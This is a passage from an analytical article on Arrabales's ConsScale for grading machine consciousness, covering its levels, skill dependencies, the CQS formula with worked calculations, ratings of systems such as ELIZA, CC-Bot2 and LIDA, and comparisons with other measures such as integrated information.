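- **Theory of mind:** attributing mental states to oneself and to others.

The last sequence has four stages, which Arrabales took from the developmental psychologist Michael Lewis. They can be illustrated with a girl who hides a biscuit tin while her brother watches.

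1. **"I know" (level 6).** She knows where the tin is.
2. **"I know I know" (level 7).** She is aware that she knows this.
3. **"I know you know" (level 8).** She realises that her brother knows it too.
4. **"I know you know I know" (level 9).** She realises that he knows that she knows. He will expect her to go to the tin, so she can mislead him by walking the other way.

Conscious Robots explains that an artificial agent reaches the first stage, a sense of "I know", once it represents how emotions affect its body. This requires less than the phrase suggests, and it is not obvious why a sense of knowing should follow. A robot could record that a low battery had put it into a cautious mode without having any sense that it knew so.

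Arrabales also defined how individual skills depend on one another. For example, CS6,4 < CS7,4 means that an agent cannot recognise itself (CS7,4) unless it has an accurate, current map of its own body (CS6,4). A skill can depend only on skills at lower levels. The relation is called a partial order because it does not hold between some pairs of skills.

The theory-of-mind skills form this chain:

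CS6,1–6 < CS7,1–5 < CS8,1–4 < CS9,1–2

The first group includes assessing one's own state and representing feelings. The second includes recognising oneself and making plans that involve oneself. The third includes treating others as subjects with intentions and working with them, and the last covers lying and learning new ways to deceive. Each group depends on all the earlier ones, so an agent cannot lie without a model of itself.

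The rule for levels is stricter than this chain. An agent could have every skill in the chain and still rate no higher than level 6 because it had never learned to use tools, which is skill CS7,7 and is not part of the chain.

The Conscious Robots website says that learning to use tools at level 7 requires the ability to model others, which appears at level 8. This conflicts with the rule that no skill depends on a higher level. In 2011 Arrabales limited the claim to learning tool use by imitation, which removes the conflict because imitation is a level 8 skill.

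Arrabales acknowledged that the levels were debatable and that other arrangements were possible. He also conceded that the scale would misjudge any consciousness radically unlike a human's, but thought this acceptable because most projects in the field were attempts to imitate the human brain.

### What changed between 2008 and 2011

The first version, in the Estoril paper of May 2008, had the same 13 ranks but no list of skills. Arrabales and colleagues gave each level from 2 upwards a characteristic behaviour as the basis for a test, although they could think of no conclusive test for level 11. They called level 3 "rational" and placed in it most programs that choose actions based on stored beliefs, desires and intentions.

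By August, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues had renamed it "adaptive", which suits an earthworm better and emphasizes learning. Levels 9 and 10 still had the same architecture in that version, and they attributed the difference to the effect of culture on how an agent uses its brain. They also deliberately left out "hybrid" agents whose abilities did not follow the human path.

The 2009 version introduced the numbered skills and the numerical score, which placed hybrid agents between the standard levels. In their 2010 journal article, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues called the score "orientative", meaning a rough guide, and presented the method as a way to estimate an agent's potential degree of consciousness.

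The 2011 version separated levels 9 and 10 by giving each its own communication component. It also increased the number of skills from 44 to 48 and moved several of them.

| Version | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | L7 | L8 | L9 | L10 | L11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 2011 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

Five skills moved down from level 4 to level 3. Three involve selecting relevant information, whether from the senses, from memory or about possible movements. The other two are judging selected things as good or bad and deciding what to store. The ability to adapt the environment to one's needs moved from level 10 to level 9.

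These moves can change a rating even when the agent stays the same. In 2009 Arrabales and his supervisors rated an earlier Adaptive-Bot, written for Unreal Tournament 3, at level 3. It could learn new reflexes and respond to damage to itself, which were then the only two skills at that level. It had none of the five skills that later moved down, so it would be at level 2 under the 2011 criteria.

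The change also makes level 4 harder to interpret. An "attentional" agent is supposed to differ from an adaptive one by having an attention mechanism that selects some contents and ignores others. In the 2011 version, an agent must already select relevant information at level 3, before it has that mechanism.

The four new skills, one at each level from 5 to 8, concern the contents of an agent's mind. At level 5, an agent must combine information from several senses into percepts that have meaning for it. At level 6, it must represent a stream of these percepts that includes its own state. At level 7, it must be able to replay the stream to itself, and at level 8, the stream must also include its models of others. These additions brought the scale closer to Arrabales's work on artificial qualia.

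The description of the scale also became broader. On the version 3 home page, Arrabales Moreno and colleagues present it as a measure of cognitive development in natural and artificial creatures. This description is more modest than calling the scale a test for consciousness, and it better fits a list of abilities.

### Standard and simplified evaluation

Arrabales defined two ways to rate an agent. The standard evaluation requires a working agent and has four steps:

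1. The evaluator lists what the agent can detect and what actions it can take in its particular environment.
2. The evaluator inspects the hardware or software to find out which components it has.
3. For each skill, the evaluator designs a test that an outside observer can carry out. Wherever possible, a test for a higher skill should also require the lower skills to work together.
4. The agent takes the tests, and the results determine its level, chart and score.

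The simplified evaluation uses only a description of the agent, so it can also rate a design that nobody has built. The evaluator infers the components and skills from the description and runs no tests. Arrabales regarded the result as an approximation of the agent's potential, and probably a very optimistic one.

An evaluator who accepted the description of CERA-CRANIUM, Arrabales's own architecture, could give it credit for learning, which he had planned but not implemented, while a standard evaluation of the robots or of CC-Bot2 would not.

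Conscious Robots' *ConsScale Calculator for First-Person Shooter Video Game Bots* gives a rating as soon as the user ticks boxes for the bot's components and behaviours. It cannot check whether the bot has them, so the quality of the rating depends entirely on how well the bot was tested beforehand.

Standard evaluations are also hard to compare across different kinds of agent. Arrabales and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on an agent's purpose, and the generic skills meet that aim, but the tests have to be specific. A robot and a game bot could both pass a test of "basic planning", though the robot might have had to plan a route through a building and the bot to keep picking up health packs. Their levels are comparable only if the tests are equally difficult, and the generic definitions do not specify how difficult a test should be.

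### From skills to game behaviour

The most detailed example of such tests is for bots in Unreal Tournament 2004. In *Assessing and Characterizing the Cognitive Power of Machine Consciousness Implementations*, Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2009) listed the objects a bot could detect (players, ammunition and weapons) and its possible actions, such as running, turning, firing and sending chat messages. They then matched the generic skills with observable behaviour in the game. These examples use the 2009 numbering.

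| Generic skill | Behaviour in the game |
|---|---|
| Selecting relevant information from memory (CS4,3) | Going straight to the nearest ammunition pack it remembers |
| Learning to use tools (CS7,7) | Using a movable box or barrel as a shield |
| Modelling others as selves (CS8,1) | Predicting an enemy's escape route and blocking it |
| Developing Machiavellian strategies (CS9,1) | Preparing an ambush |

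The tool test is one of the more careful ones because it excludes weapons and vehicles, which the game already gives the bot the ability to use. The bot has to find a new use for an object. Even then, the behaviour shows only that the bot uses a tool. To conclude that it learned to do so, which is the skill being tested, an observer would need to know that nobody had programmed the trick with the barrel.

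The problem is clearest for CS3,1, the ability to acquire new responses. Arrabales and colleagues illustrate this skill with behaviour that improves a bot's score, such as shooting other players when it detects them. A bot with one fixed rule, to fire at any visible player, would do the same. That rule is a level 2 reflex, so the behaviour does not show whether an agent is at level 3 or level 2.

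A test of learning has to show that experience changes behaviour. The evaluator could record how a new bot behaves, let it play, and then put it back in the same situation. The Adaptive-Bot for Unreal Tournament 3 would have suited such a test. It began with a single reflex, backing away from collisions, and could learn to run to a safer place when it was taking damage. Arrabales and colleagues recognised that a learning agent's profile will change over time, and suggested using the scale to follow its progress. Their test for CS3,1 would be much stronger if it required comparing the agent's behaviour before and after experience.

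Other tests have the same weakness. A bot can demonstrate CS3,2, which involves using its own state to learn new behaviour, by looking for health packs when its health is low. The example for the emotion-related skills at level 6 is a bot that avoids risks, as if scared, when its health is very low and it can find no health packs. A programmer could produce either behaviour with a simple rule about the bot's health, even though the two examples are three levels apart on the scale.

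CS4,10 is the ability to represent where objects are in relation to oneself, and its test includes good shooting accuracy. Pogamut gives the bot the positions of the objects it detects, so accurate shooting may show only that the program can calculate an angle.

CS5,6, the formation of meaningful percepts, was added in 2011 and has a better test. A bot might demonstrate it by marking parts of the map as dangerous, provided that nobody had specifically programmed it to do so. Checking that condition requires inspecting the code, so adding the same condition to the tests of learning would make much better use of the architectural inspection.

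In the 2009 version, a single test also covers the first six skills at level 7, from relating oneself to what one perceives to imagining the outcome of a plan. The evaluator has to decide whether the bot's behaviour indicates "a sense of self", so one judgement can determine the result for all six. Arrabales and colleagues suggested variants of the mirror test, but by 2011 Arrabales acknowledged that these are difficult to set up in a shooting game. He also gave imagination a separate test, in which the bot attacks with a strategy it has imagined rather than learned from rewards.

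Level 10 combines accurate verbal report and passing a Turing test in one entry, and the BotPrize is the suggested test for games. It is a poor test of verbal report, since the organisers of the 2010 contest disabled or altered features such as chat. Arrabales and colleagues also mention a conventional Turing test through the game's chat, which would be more suitable. UT^2 and MirrorBot later passed the BotPrize, so they would have met the suggested standard without conversing. Neither bot would have reached level 10 this way, because that requires meeting every lower level, but both would have earned credit for a level 10 skill.

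Arrabales and colleagues warned that human observers readily attribute mental states to a bot that has none, and recommended protocols such as the BotPrize to reduce the risk. Hiding the players' identities helps, because judges who don't know which players are bots cannot simply rate them according to their expectations. But the contest still measures what the judges attribute to a player. MirrorBot did well by copying the judges' own behaviour, and inspecting its code would reveal this more reliably than a better protocol for observers.

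Arrabales, Ledezma and Sanchis (2013) returned to the video-game version in *ConsScale FPS* and thanked two people at the University of Southern Maine for feedback about Discordia, one of the 2010 finalists. People who know a bot well can supply information that watching it play does not. The game itself limits testing at the highest levels, since a deathmatch gives a bot little opportunity to develop a culture, whatever its abilities. Arrabales and colleagues concluded that levels 9 and 10 could be tested satisfactorily only in an extremely complex environment, such as the real world.

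## The numerical score and the five systems rated with it

Arrabales supplemented the levels with a numerical score, the ConsScale Quantitative Score (CQS), which runs from 0 to 1000. Unlike the level, the CQS takes every skill into account, but it is meant to favour agents that fill the levels in order. The table shows the scores that Arrabales Moreno gives for agents with every skill up to a certain level and none above it.

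| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQS | 0 | 0.18 | 2.22 | 12.21 | 41.23 | 101.08 | 200.03 | 341.45 | 524.54 | 745.74 | 1000 |

The score rises by more with each level, from about 2 points between levels 2 and 3 to 254 between levels 10 and 11. Arrabales Moreno calls this rise exponential. A strictly exponential score would grow by the same factor at each level, but here the factor falls from about 12 near the bottom of the scale to 1.3 at the top.

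### The formula in three steps

The first step gives each level from 2 to 11 its own score, L. Suppose the agent has n of the Jᵢ skills listed at level i, and J is the largest number of skills listed at any level. Then:

Lᵢ = ((n + J − Jᵢ) / J)³

Lᵢ is 0 if the agent has none of the skills at level i and 1 if it has all of them. In the 2011 version, J is 8 because level 7 has eight skills and no other level has more.

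The second step adds the levels together in a Cumulative Level Score, or CLS:

CLS = (L₂/1)² + (L₃/2)² + (L₄/3)² + … + (L₁₁/10)²

Higher levels count for much less in this sum. A complete level 2 contributes 1, a complete level 3 contributes 0.25 and a complete level 11 only 0.01. The largest possible total is about 1.55.

The third step stretches that narrow range into a score from 0 to 1000:

CQS = (exp(CLS⁵ / 0.97062765) − 1) / 10

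Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Subtracting 1 makes the score 0 for an agent with no skills, and the constant 0.97062765 makes it 1000 for an agent with all 48. Arrabales and colleagues presented the same equations in 2009, when J was 10 because level 4 then had ten skills.

Arrabales Moreno wanted L to show how far an agent satisfies a level, regardless of how many skills the level has, but the formula doesn't achieve this. An agent with four of the eight skills at level 7 gets an L of 0.125 there, while an agent with three of the six at level 6 gets 0.244, although each has half. An agent with only one of the three skills at level 10 gets 0.42. These differences come from the term J − Jᵢ, which is the number of skills in the longest list minus the number in the level's own list. Once an agent has at least one skill at a level, the formula adds this difference to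 its skill count.

The same term makes the levels depend on one another. If Arrabales added a ninth skill to level 7 of the scale, CC-Bot2's score would rise from 0.51 to about 0.60, even though the bot has no skills at that level.

### CC-Bot2's score worked through

Arrabales Moreno credited CC-Bot2 with eleven skills. The table shows what they contribute.

| Level | Skills met | L | Contribution to CLS |
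|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 of 1 | (8/8)³ = 1 | 1.0000 |
| 3 | 6 of 7 | (7/8)³ = 0.670 | 0.1122 |
| 4 | 2 of 5 | (5/8)³ = 0.244 | 0.0066 |
| 5 | 2 of 6 | (4/8)³ = 0.125 | 0.0010 |

The contributions add up to a CLS of about 1.120. Its fifth power is 1.761, and dividing by 0.97062765 gives 1.814. Raising e to that power gives 6.135, and subtracting 1 and dividing by 10 gives the published score of 0.51.

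Nearly nine-tenths of the CLS comes from one skill, producing fixed reflexes. The four skills at levels 4 and 5 raise the score only from 0.48 to 0.51. They are learning by trial and error, locating objects relative to oneself, pursuing several goals, and learning from rewards.

Three of the eleven credits are also doubtful. Arrabales Moreno credited CC-Bot2 with acquiring new responses, learning by trial and error and learning from rewards, but learning was a planned part of the architecture that he had not implemented. Without these three skills, the bot would score about 0.26 and still be at level 2.

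### How much one skill can change

Arrabales did not publish the variations that follow. They are new calculations with his formula.

CC-Bot2 lacked only one level 3 skill, choosing what to store in memory (CS3,7). With that skill it would reach level 3 and score about 2.46, almost five times its actual score. If it lost its reflexes but kept its other ten skills, it would score about 0.0000025.

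Adaptive-Bot, the worked example in *ConsScale Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, also had eleven skills, ten of them the same as CC-Bot2's. Its other skill was choosing what to store, whereas CC-Bot2 was rated as having the ability to learn by trial and error instead. On the 2011 list, Adaptive-Bot would be at level 3 with a score of about 2.30, compared with level 2 and 0.51 for CC-Bot2. The difference depends entirely on which of these two skills Arrabales placed at the lower level.

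One of them, choosing what to store, was in fact among the five skills he moved down from level 4 in 2011. CC-Bot2, the contest winner, is rated as having both of the original level 3 skills. Under the 2009 rules it would have been an "adaptive" agent at level 3, with a score of about 2.6, and it is rated "reactive" only because of the revision.

The next table starts from a complete agent, with all 48 skills and a score of 1000, and removes one skill at a time.

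| Level of the one missing skill | Agent's level | CQS |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 2 | 32 |
| 4 | 3 | 186 |
| 5 | 4 | 376 |
| 7 | 6 | 640 |
| 9 | 8 | 776 |
| 11 | 10 | 746 |

An agent that could hold several conscious conversations, invent tools and deceive its rivals, but had no fixed reflexes, would score 0.005, while an agent with only reflexes would score 0.18. A designer might well build a program that considers every response and has no fixed ones, although such an agent may be impossible if reflexes are, as Arrabales treats them, a foundation for everything above them. The program would rank below a virus, Arrabales's example of level 2.

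The table also contradicts Arrabales Moreno's claim in the thesis that an agent's level can be worked out from its CQS by finding which two reference scores it falls between. By this method, the agent with one gap at level 3, which scores 32, would be at level 4, but it is at level 2. In the last two rows, the agent at level 8 scores higher than the one at level 10. The method works for agents with few skills above their own level, as most of those he rated are, but it can fail badly for the uneven agents that the score was designed to describe.

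### Arrabales's reasons for the weighting

Arrabales and colleagues explain that L rises steeply because skills at the same level reinforce one another, so each new skill should be worth more to an agent that already has several. At level 7, for example, the first skill adds 0.002 to L and the eighth adds 0.33. They call the curve exponential, although it is cubic.

The CLS is meant to stop strong results at high levels from hiding weak ones lower down. The last step then rewards agents that follow the order of the levels. Arrabales Moreno thinks an agent that can take in information, adapt and pay attention is better than one that can switch between tasks and plan but lacks those three abilities, if the second kind is possible at all. He wanted the score to favour designs inspired by biology over other routes to a conscious machine.

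These reasons support some weighting of this general shape, but they don't explain why the exponents should be 3, 2 and 5. Arrabales Moreno doesn't derive the exponents from any measurement of how much skills reinforce one another. A researcher could measure this in a game bot by adding planning and attention separately and then together, and checking whether the pair improved the bot's play by more than the sum of the separate improvements.

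The formula doesn't always favour the agent that completes the levels in order either. Arrabales Moreno compares an agent A, which completes levels 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 but not level 4, with an agent B, which completes levels 2, 3 and 4 and has no higher skills. A is at level 3 and B at level 4. He says that the weighting penalises agents like A and favours those like B. Missing level 4 does lower A's score a great deal, because completing it would bring the score to 200. But even with no level 4 skills at all, A would score about 17.3, which is still higher than B's 12.21.

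That result is defensible, since A has 28 skills and B has 13. But it means that the more advanced agent by level can be the less advanced one by score, so someone using the scale has to decide which measure to trust.

### The five ratings

In December 2010, *The Cognitive Development of Machine Consciousness Implementations* proposed using a revised ConsScale to assess the cognitive capabilities of existing systems. The thesis, submitted two months later, rated five existing systems by the simplified method, without running any tests.

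The oldest system is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot. It looks for keywords in what the user types and uses a script to turn them into a reply. The list also includes CC-Bot2 and a system by Hugo Gravato Marques and Owen Holland that gives a robot a simple form of imagination. Before acting, the robot simulates its possible movements and what it would sense as a result, then uses the simulation to choose a movement, for instance when it has to knock over an object. Marques and Holland worked with CRONOS, a robot built to resemble the human body, and its simulated counterpart SIMNOS.

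The other two are designs for a whole mind. LIDA, Stan Franklin's successor to the navy program IDA, is based mainly on global workspace theory. The last is by Pentti Haikonen, who had helped Arrabales during his stay at Nokia. It represents information as patterns of signals spread across networks of artificial neurons that learn to associate them.

| System | Skills at levels 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 | Higher skills | Total | CQS | Level |
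|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 1, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.19 | 2 |
| CC-Bot2 | 1, 6, 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 11 | 0.51 | 2 |
| Functional imagination | 1, 7, 5, 1, 1 | 4 | 19 | 12.37 | 4 |
| LIDA | 1, 7, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | 30 | 102.27 | 6 |
| Haikonen's architecture | 1, 7, 5, 6, 6 | 6 | 31 | 114.39 | 6 |

Counting skills puts the five systems in the same order as the CQS does, so the weighting in the CQS changes only the distances between them. LIDA has fewer than three times as many skills as CC-Bot2 but about 200 times its score, a ratio that means little if the CQS only shows rank order.

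The formula reproduces the first four scores to within a hundredth of a point, but not the fifth. Arrabales Moreno lists five level 7 skills for Haikonen's architecture, which would give it about 105.7. The published score of 114.39 requires six. Either the list omits a skill or the calculation included one too many. The ranking is the same either way, but the difference of about 8.7 points is more than half of the 12-point gap between the two leading systems.

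The two highest ratings, for LIDA and Haikonen's architecture, are the least certain because neither design had been fully implemented. If a system was supposed to develop over time, Arrabales Moreno rated the level it might finally reach. He says that only extensive tests of complete versions could show whether either design would reach level 7. In Haikonen's architecture, a concept of self might emerge as the machine builds up its own picture of the world. Franklin said in a personal communication that LIDA would need extra modules for this.

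The ranking thus compares what two designers hoped to build with what others had built. CC-Bot2 had played in a public contest, where anyone could see it fail, while the complete LIDA had not been built and so could not be observed in the same way.

### Skills without their prerequisites

ELIZA's fifth skill, CS9,3 (accurate communication of mental content), is a surprising one because it belongs to the level that Arrabales compares with a four-year-old child. He says that ELIZA supposedly has this skill, but that its score stays low because the content it communicates does not come from a suitable combination of lower abilities. CS9,3 does add very little to ELIZA's score, about 0.0004.

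But it is hard to see why ELIZA should get the credit. It can reply fluently, for example by asking about the user's mother, without reporting anything that happens inside the program. If ELIZA has no mental content, it cannot communicate that content accurately.

The credit also conflicts with the scale's own rules about which skills depend on which others. One chain of dependencies covers the development of qualia:

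CS4,5 < CS5,6 < CS6,6 < CS7,8 < CS8,6 < CS9,3 < CS10,1

The sequence starts with representing where objects are, continues through the four skills about mental contents that Arrabales added in 2011, and only then reaches accurate communication. ELIZA has none of the five skills that CS9,3 is supposed to require.

Three other ratings have the same problem. Haikonen's architecture gets CS9,3 without CS8,6, the skill just before it in the chain. LIDA gets credit for modelling others as selves (CS8,1) without self-recognition (CS7,4) or plans that include itself (CS7,5), both earlier in the theory-of-mind chain. The functional-imagination system has three of the level 7 skills in that chain but only one of the six level 6 skills they depend on. Of the five systems, only CC-Bot2 fits both chains, because it has no skills above level 5.

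Either some of these credits are wrong or the dependencies are not strict, since strict dependencies would rule out these combinations. Arrabales Moreno does allow for "atypical" profiles, such as that of a robot programmed to recognise itself although it lacks the lower skills. He writes that an uneven profile in people and animals usually results from brain damage or a genetic disease, while in a machine it could mean a design aimed at one task or a trick meant to fool other tests. Identifying such cases is a good use for a profile, but a scripted trick should earn no credit for the skill it imitates.

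He nevertheless concludes that the hierarchy agrees with the constraints engineers have met in building such systems, and that the higher functions clearly need the lower ones. The five ratings only weakly support this. The rated systems have many low-level skills and few high-level ones, but engineers would probably build the easier abilities first even if the harder ones didn't depend on them.

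### Arrabales's own reservations

Arrabales Moreno acknowledges several weaknesses of the method. The first is that it treats each skill as either present or absent. He mentions a robot, in work by Takeno, Inaba and Suzuki, that recognised itself in a mirror 70 percent of the time. An evaluator has to rate it as either capable of self-recognition or not. He suggests giving credit for partial success, or calculating L with fuzzy logic, which handles statements that are true to a degree.

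Partial credit would help most where the score is most sensitive. If CC-Bot2 chose correctly what to store 70 percent of the time, and that counted as 0.7 of a skill in L, the bot would score about 1.29. Under the existing rule, an evaluator has to choose between 0.51 and 2.46. The level would still need a cut-off, because an agent either completes level 3 or does not.

Evaluators can also interpret the same skill very differently. CS3,4, for example, is the selection of relevant information about movement. For CC-Bot2, Arrabales Moreno took it to mean discarding unsuitable actions, such as shooting at walls while running away. For the functional-imagination robot, it might mean choosing in advance the arm movements that lead towards the object it has to knock over. The second could take far more work to achieve, but he treats the two as cognitively equivalent, and each counts as one skill.

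No available method solves this problem. Standard evaluations can compare two agents fairly only if both are designed for the same environment. The simplified evaluation can compare a chatbot with a robot, but its results depend heavily on how the evaluator interprets each skill.

Arrabales and colleagues wrote in 2009 that a single aggregated score would not be enough to characterise a machine's level of consciousness, because different systems may be strong in different respects. The scale therefore also has a radar chart, which plots the L of each level from 2 to 10 on its own axis. ELIZA's chart would show a small spike at level 9, which cannot be seen from its CQS of 0.19.

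Arrabales and colleagues compare the chart to a clock face on which human-level machine consciousness would fill all twelve hours. They place the systems of 2009 mostly within the first three hours. The chart doesn't use the squares and fifth powers, but it still uses L, so levels with short lists distort it too.

Although the scale grades abilities and not experience, Arrabales Moreno suggests in the thesis that phenomenal states might be correlated with how well a system's functions work together, and that this cooperation is a plausible requirement for forming qualia. The ratings cannot support that suggestion, because the evaluator only ticks off individual skills, and the formula raises the score on the assumption that they work together.

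### Raising a bot's level with Soar

Arrabales Moreno also used the scale as a plan for improving his bots. He expected that a version of CC-Bot at about level 4 or 5 could, in theory, pass the game version of the Turing test. To pass a more demanding Turing test, a bot would need to reach level 10.

Castillo, González and colleagues, a group in Colombia and Spain, later followed this plan in *Hacia las arquitecturas cognitivas conscientes* ("Towards conscious cognitive architectures", 2015). They started from CC-Bot2's eleven skills and used the list to choose what to build next. They combined CERA-CRANIUM with Soar, a general architecture that other researchers had used for game characters, and made four main additions.

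The simplest was a memory for objects. Health packs and ammunition always appear in the same places in Unreal Tournament 2004, and human players remember where. A new processor, RememberItems, lists the places where the bot has picked things up, with one list for health and shields and another for everything else. When the bot runs low, the processor proposes going to the nearest suitable place. This gave the bot CS3,7, the one level 3 skill CC-Bot2 had lacked. By the formula, adding this skill alone would have raised CC-Bot2's score from 0.51 to 2.46.

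The largest addition was a system for making decisions. The original bot selected one action of each type in every cycle, about four times a second, according to activation. The new version passes all the proposed actions to Soar, which chooses just one. It learns which to prefer as follows:

1. The bot has "drives", numbers that rise as its needs grow. A drive above a threshold combines with what the bot can see to produce a motivation, and the strongest motivation becomes part of the bot's internal state.
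2. The bot's "mood" starts from an ideal value of 100 and falls as the drives rise, with a weight for each drive. Different weights give the bot a different "personality".
3. If an action improves the mood by more than a set amount, it counts as a reward. If the mood falls by more than a set amount, it counts as a punishment.
4. The bot adjusts its estimate of how good that action is in that situation.

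For the last step, Castillo and colleagues used the learning method SARSA, which updates the value of an action using the reward and the estimated value of the action the bot takes next. Q-learning, the method behind two of CC-Bot1's old opponents, instead uses the value of the action that seems best in the next situation. Castillo and colleagues thought Q-learning was unsuitable for such a chaotic game, because the situation may change before the bot can take that action.

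The other two additions were more modest. A danger map records where players die. Each death raises the danger value of the nearest point on the map, and raises the values of the surrounding points by a quarter as much. The bot's own deaths count for more than other players'. A "risk" setting widens the range of actions the bot can choose from, depending on the scores in the match, to imitate players who lose concentration.

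The new bot has 20 skills by the team's account, and rates level 3 with a CQS of 7.21. Three of its new skills are at level 6, "emotional": assessing its own state, letting that assessment affect its body, and representing those effects ("feelings" in ConsScale). The team attributes all three to the bot's system of drives and motivations. This is the loose interpretation that worried Arrabales, since a weighted sum of the bot's needs can count as a "feeling" if the evaluator is willing to call it one.

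The case also confirms the doubt about CC-Bot2's learning. Reinforcement learning was one of the main things Castillo and colleagues added, but it added nothing to the score for CS5,4, the skill of learning from rewards, because CC-Bot2's rating already included that skill.

The CQS ranks this bot differently from a plain count of skills. The bot has one more skill than the functional-imagination system but scores 7.21 against 12.37, because it lacks one level 4 skill, basic planning, which is the ability to work out its next few actions in sequence. Whether the imagination system is more advanced depends on whether planning deserves so much weight, and the scores can't settle that because the weight is built into them.

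The team had trouble saying how far the bot was from level 4, which begins at a CQS of 12.21. They described it as far away based on its CQS, then argued from its CLS that it was very close. The scores support both descriptions, since the bot is halfway from level 3 to level 4 in CQS and 72 percent of the way in CLS. It has four of the five skills that level 4 requires.

They proposed adding basic planning next. They thought it very possible that this would also give the bot the only level 5 skill it lacked, CS5,5, which is planning that takes all its goals into account. The bot would then rise two levels, and its score would go from 7.21 to about 43.4. If the planner could handle only one goal at a time, the bot would stop at level 4 with a score of about 21.5.

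## Other ways of grading consciousness in machines

Asking how far Castillo and colleagues' bot was from level 4 only makes sense if the abilities associated with consciousness can be ranked in a single order. Other researchers have graded machines without such a ranking. Some look for a short list of capacities or a similarity to the brain, while others measure how strongly a system's parts interact or how well it fits several theories of consciousness.

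### What Arrabales wanted from a measure

In their 2009 paper on measurement strategies, Arrabales and colleagues listed six requirements for a good measure of machine consciousness:

1. It applies to any machine, whatever the machine is made of.
2. It applies whatever job the machine does.
3. Existing computers can calculate it in a reasonable time.
4. It gives both a qualitative and a quantitative grade, with room for intermediate degrees.
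5. It describes several aspects of consciousness separately.
6. It combines behaviour with an inspection of the machine's inner workings.

The scales doctors use for coma patients fail the first two requirements because they were designed for humans. Measures of brain activity fail the first. The Turing test fails the last three, and is too demanding to measure levels below the human one. Arrabales and his colleagues presented ConsScale as an attempt to meet the fourth and fifth requirements.

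The fourth requirement assumes that consciousness comes in degrees, which is disputed. A method that gave only the probability that a machine is conscious at all would fail this requirement, even if its evidence were strong.

The table compares ConsScale with its main alternatives. Integrated information and causal density are both measures of how a system's parts interact.

| Method | What the evaluator observes | What the evaluator infers | Output |
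|---|---|---|---|
| ConsScale | Components and cognitive skills | How far the abilities associated with consciousness have developed | A level, a score and a chart |
| Aleksander and Dunmall's axioms | Mechanisms for five capacities | Whether the machine could be minimally conscious | A checklist |
| Gamez's ordinal probability scale | Physical likeness to a human brain | Whether experience is more likely in this machine than in others | A place in a ranking |
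| Integrated information (Tononi) | Causal relations among the parts | How much experience there is | A number, Φ |
| Causal density (Seth) | The activity of the parts over time | How complex the system's dynamics are, as a possible sign of consciousness | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Indicators (Butlin, Long and colleagues) | Architecture and information processing | How much support several theories give to the idea that the system is conscious | A list of properties, used to inform a probability |

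### Five axioms and a likeness to the brain

Igor Aleksander, an engineer at Imperial College London, and Barry Dunmall published their axioms in 2003. They divided a person's experience of being conscious into parts and asked what mechanisms a machine would need for each. Their five capacities are depiction (representing parts of the world as "out there"), imagination, attention, planning and emotion. A robot looking for a cup, for example, would need to represent the kitchen around it, picture the cup behind a closed door, choose where to look, run through possible actions and evaluate them. They used "axioms" to mean formal statements of intuitive beliefs and did not claim to have built a rigorous deductive system.

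ConsScale includes capacities similar to those in Aleksander and Dunmall's five axioms, but it spreads them over several levels, with attention at level 4 and imagination at level 7, while the axioms are unordered. A program without fixed reflexes loses nearly all its ConsScale score but would lose nothing on the axioms. However, the axioms work as a checklist, so they cannot distinguish two machines that have all five capacities to very different extents. They are also as much their designers' choice as ConsScale's items are, since they come from Aleksander and Dunmall's own reflection on experience.

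Gamez started from the human brain, the one kind of system that nearly everyone agrees can be conscious. If someone replaced a person's neurons with chips that did exactly the same job, the person would behave as before, so no behavioural test could show whether the material mattered to experience. Gamez therefore ranked systems by how closely they resemble the brain in properties such as material, speed and size, as a guide to how willing people should be to attribute experience to them. The scale is ordinal, so it could rank experience as more likely in one machine than in another, but not show how much more likely.

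This ranking can differ sharply from Arrabales's. LIDA and Haikonen's architecture share level 6 on ConsScale, but Haikonen's artificial neurons would probably put his design well above LIDA's conventional software. NeuroBot, with its simulated neurons, should also rank above CC-Bot2.

Arrabales and colleagues had argued in the Estoril paper against judging artificial agents by criteria drawn from the brain. They wrote that even if a program includes a simulated thalamus and cortex, it makes no sense to treat a strong connection between them as a sign of consciousness, because such designs are so far from a realistic brain. That is a good reason not to require brain-like parts, but a weaker objection to Gamez, who used likeness only to compare probabilities. ConsScale does not provide such probabilities, which Arrabales Moreno and colleagues explicitly left aside in their 2010 article. An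 evaluator could sensibly use both scales, ConsScale for what a machine can do and Gamez's for how likely it is to feel anything.

Gamez's scale doesn't need a list of skills, but someone still has to decide which similarities to the brain matter and how much. A slow machine made of living neurons resembles a brain in its material, while a fast silicon machine resembles one in its speed, and studying the brain doesn't settle which similarity should count for more.

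### Measuring how the parts interact

Tononi's measure, Φ, quantifies integrated information, which *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues, 2017) loosely defines as the information that a network generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate independently. For example, the millions of light detectors in a digital camera's sensor can register an enormous number of different pictures, but they do not affect one another. Cutting the sensor in half would lose no information about how the detectors interact, so its Φ is zero.

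Calculating Φ requires finding the cut that makes the least difference. A system of 20 parts, the number of processors in CC-Bot2, can be cut in two in 524,287 ways, and each added part roughly doubles that number. Exact calculation is therefore impossible for large systems, which conflicts with Arrabales's third requirement.

The theory behind Φ makes a much stronger claim than ConsScale. According to *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), the theory starts from the properties of experience, derives the physical properties that a conscious system should have, and identifies the experience with the system's cause-effect structure. That structure belongs to the physical hardware, so if ELIZA and a complete version of LIDA ran on the same computer, an evaluator would have to examine the computer in both cases, and the difference between ConsScale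 levels 2 and 6 might not matter. Supporters of the theory generally expect ordinary digital computers to have almost no consciousness, whatever program they run.

Anil Seth's causal density requires less theory. It uses a statistical test in which one part of a system influences another if its past activity helps to predict the other's future, beyond what the other's own past already predicts. For a system of n parts, the simplest version is:

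causal density = number of significant influences / n(n − 1)

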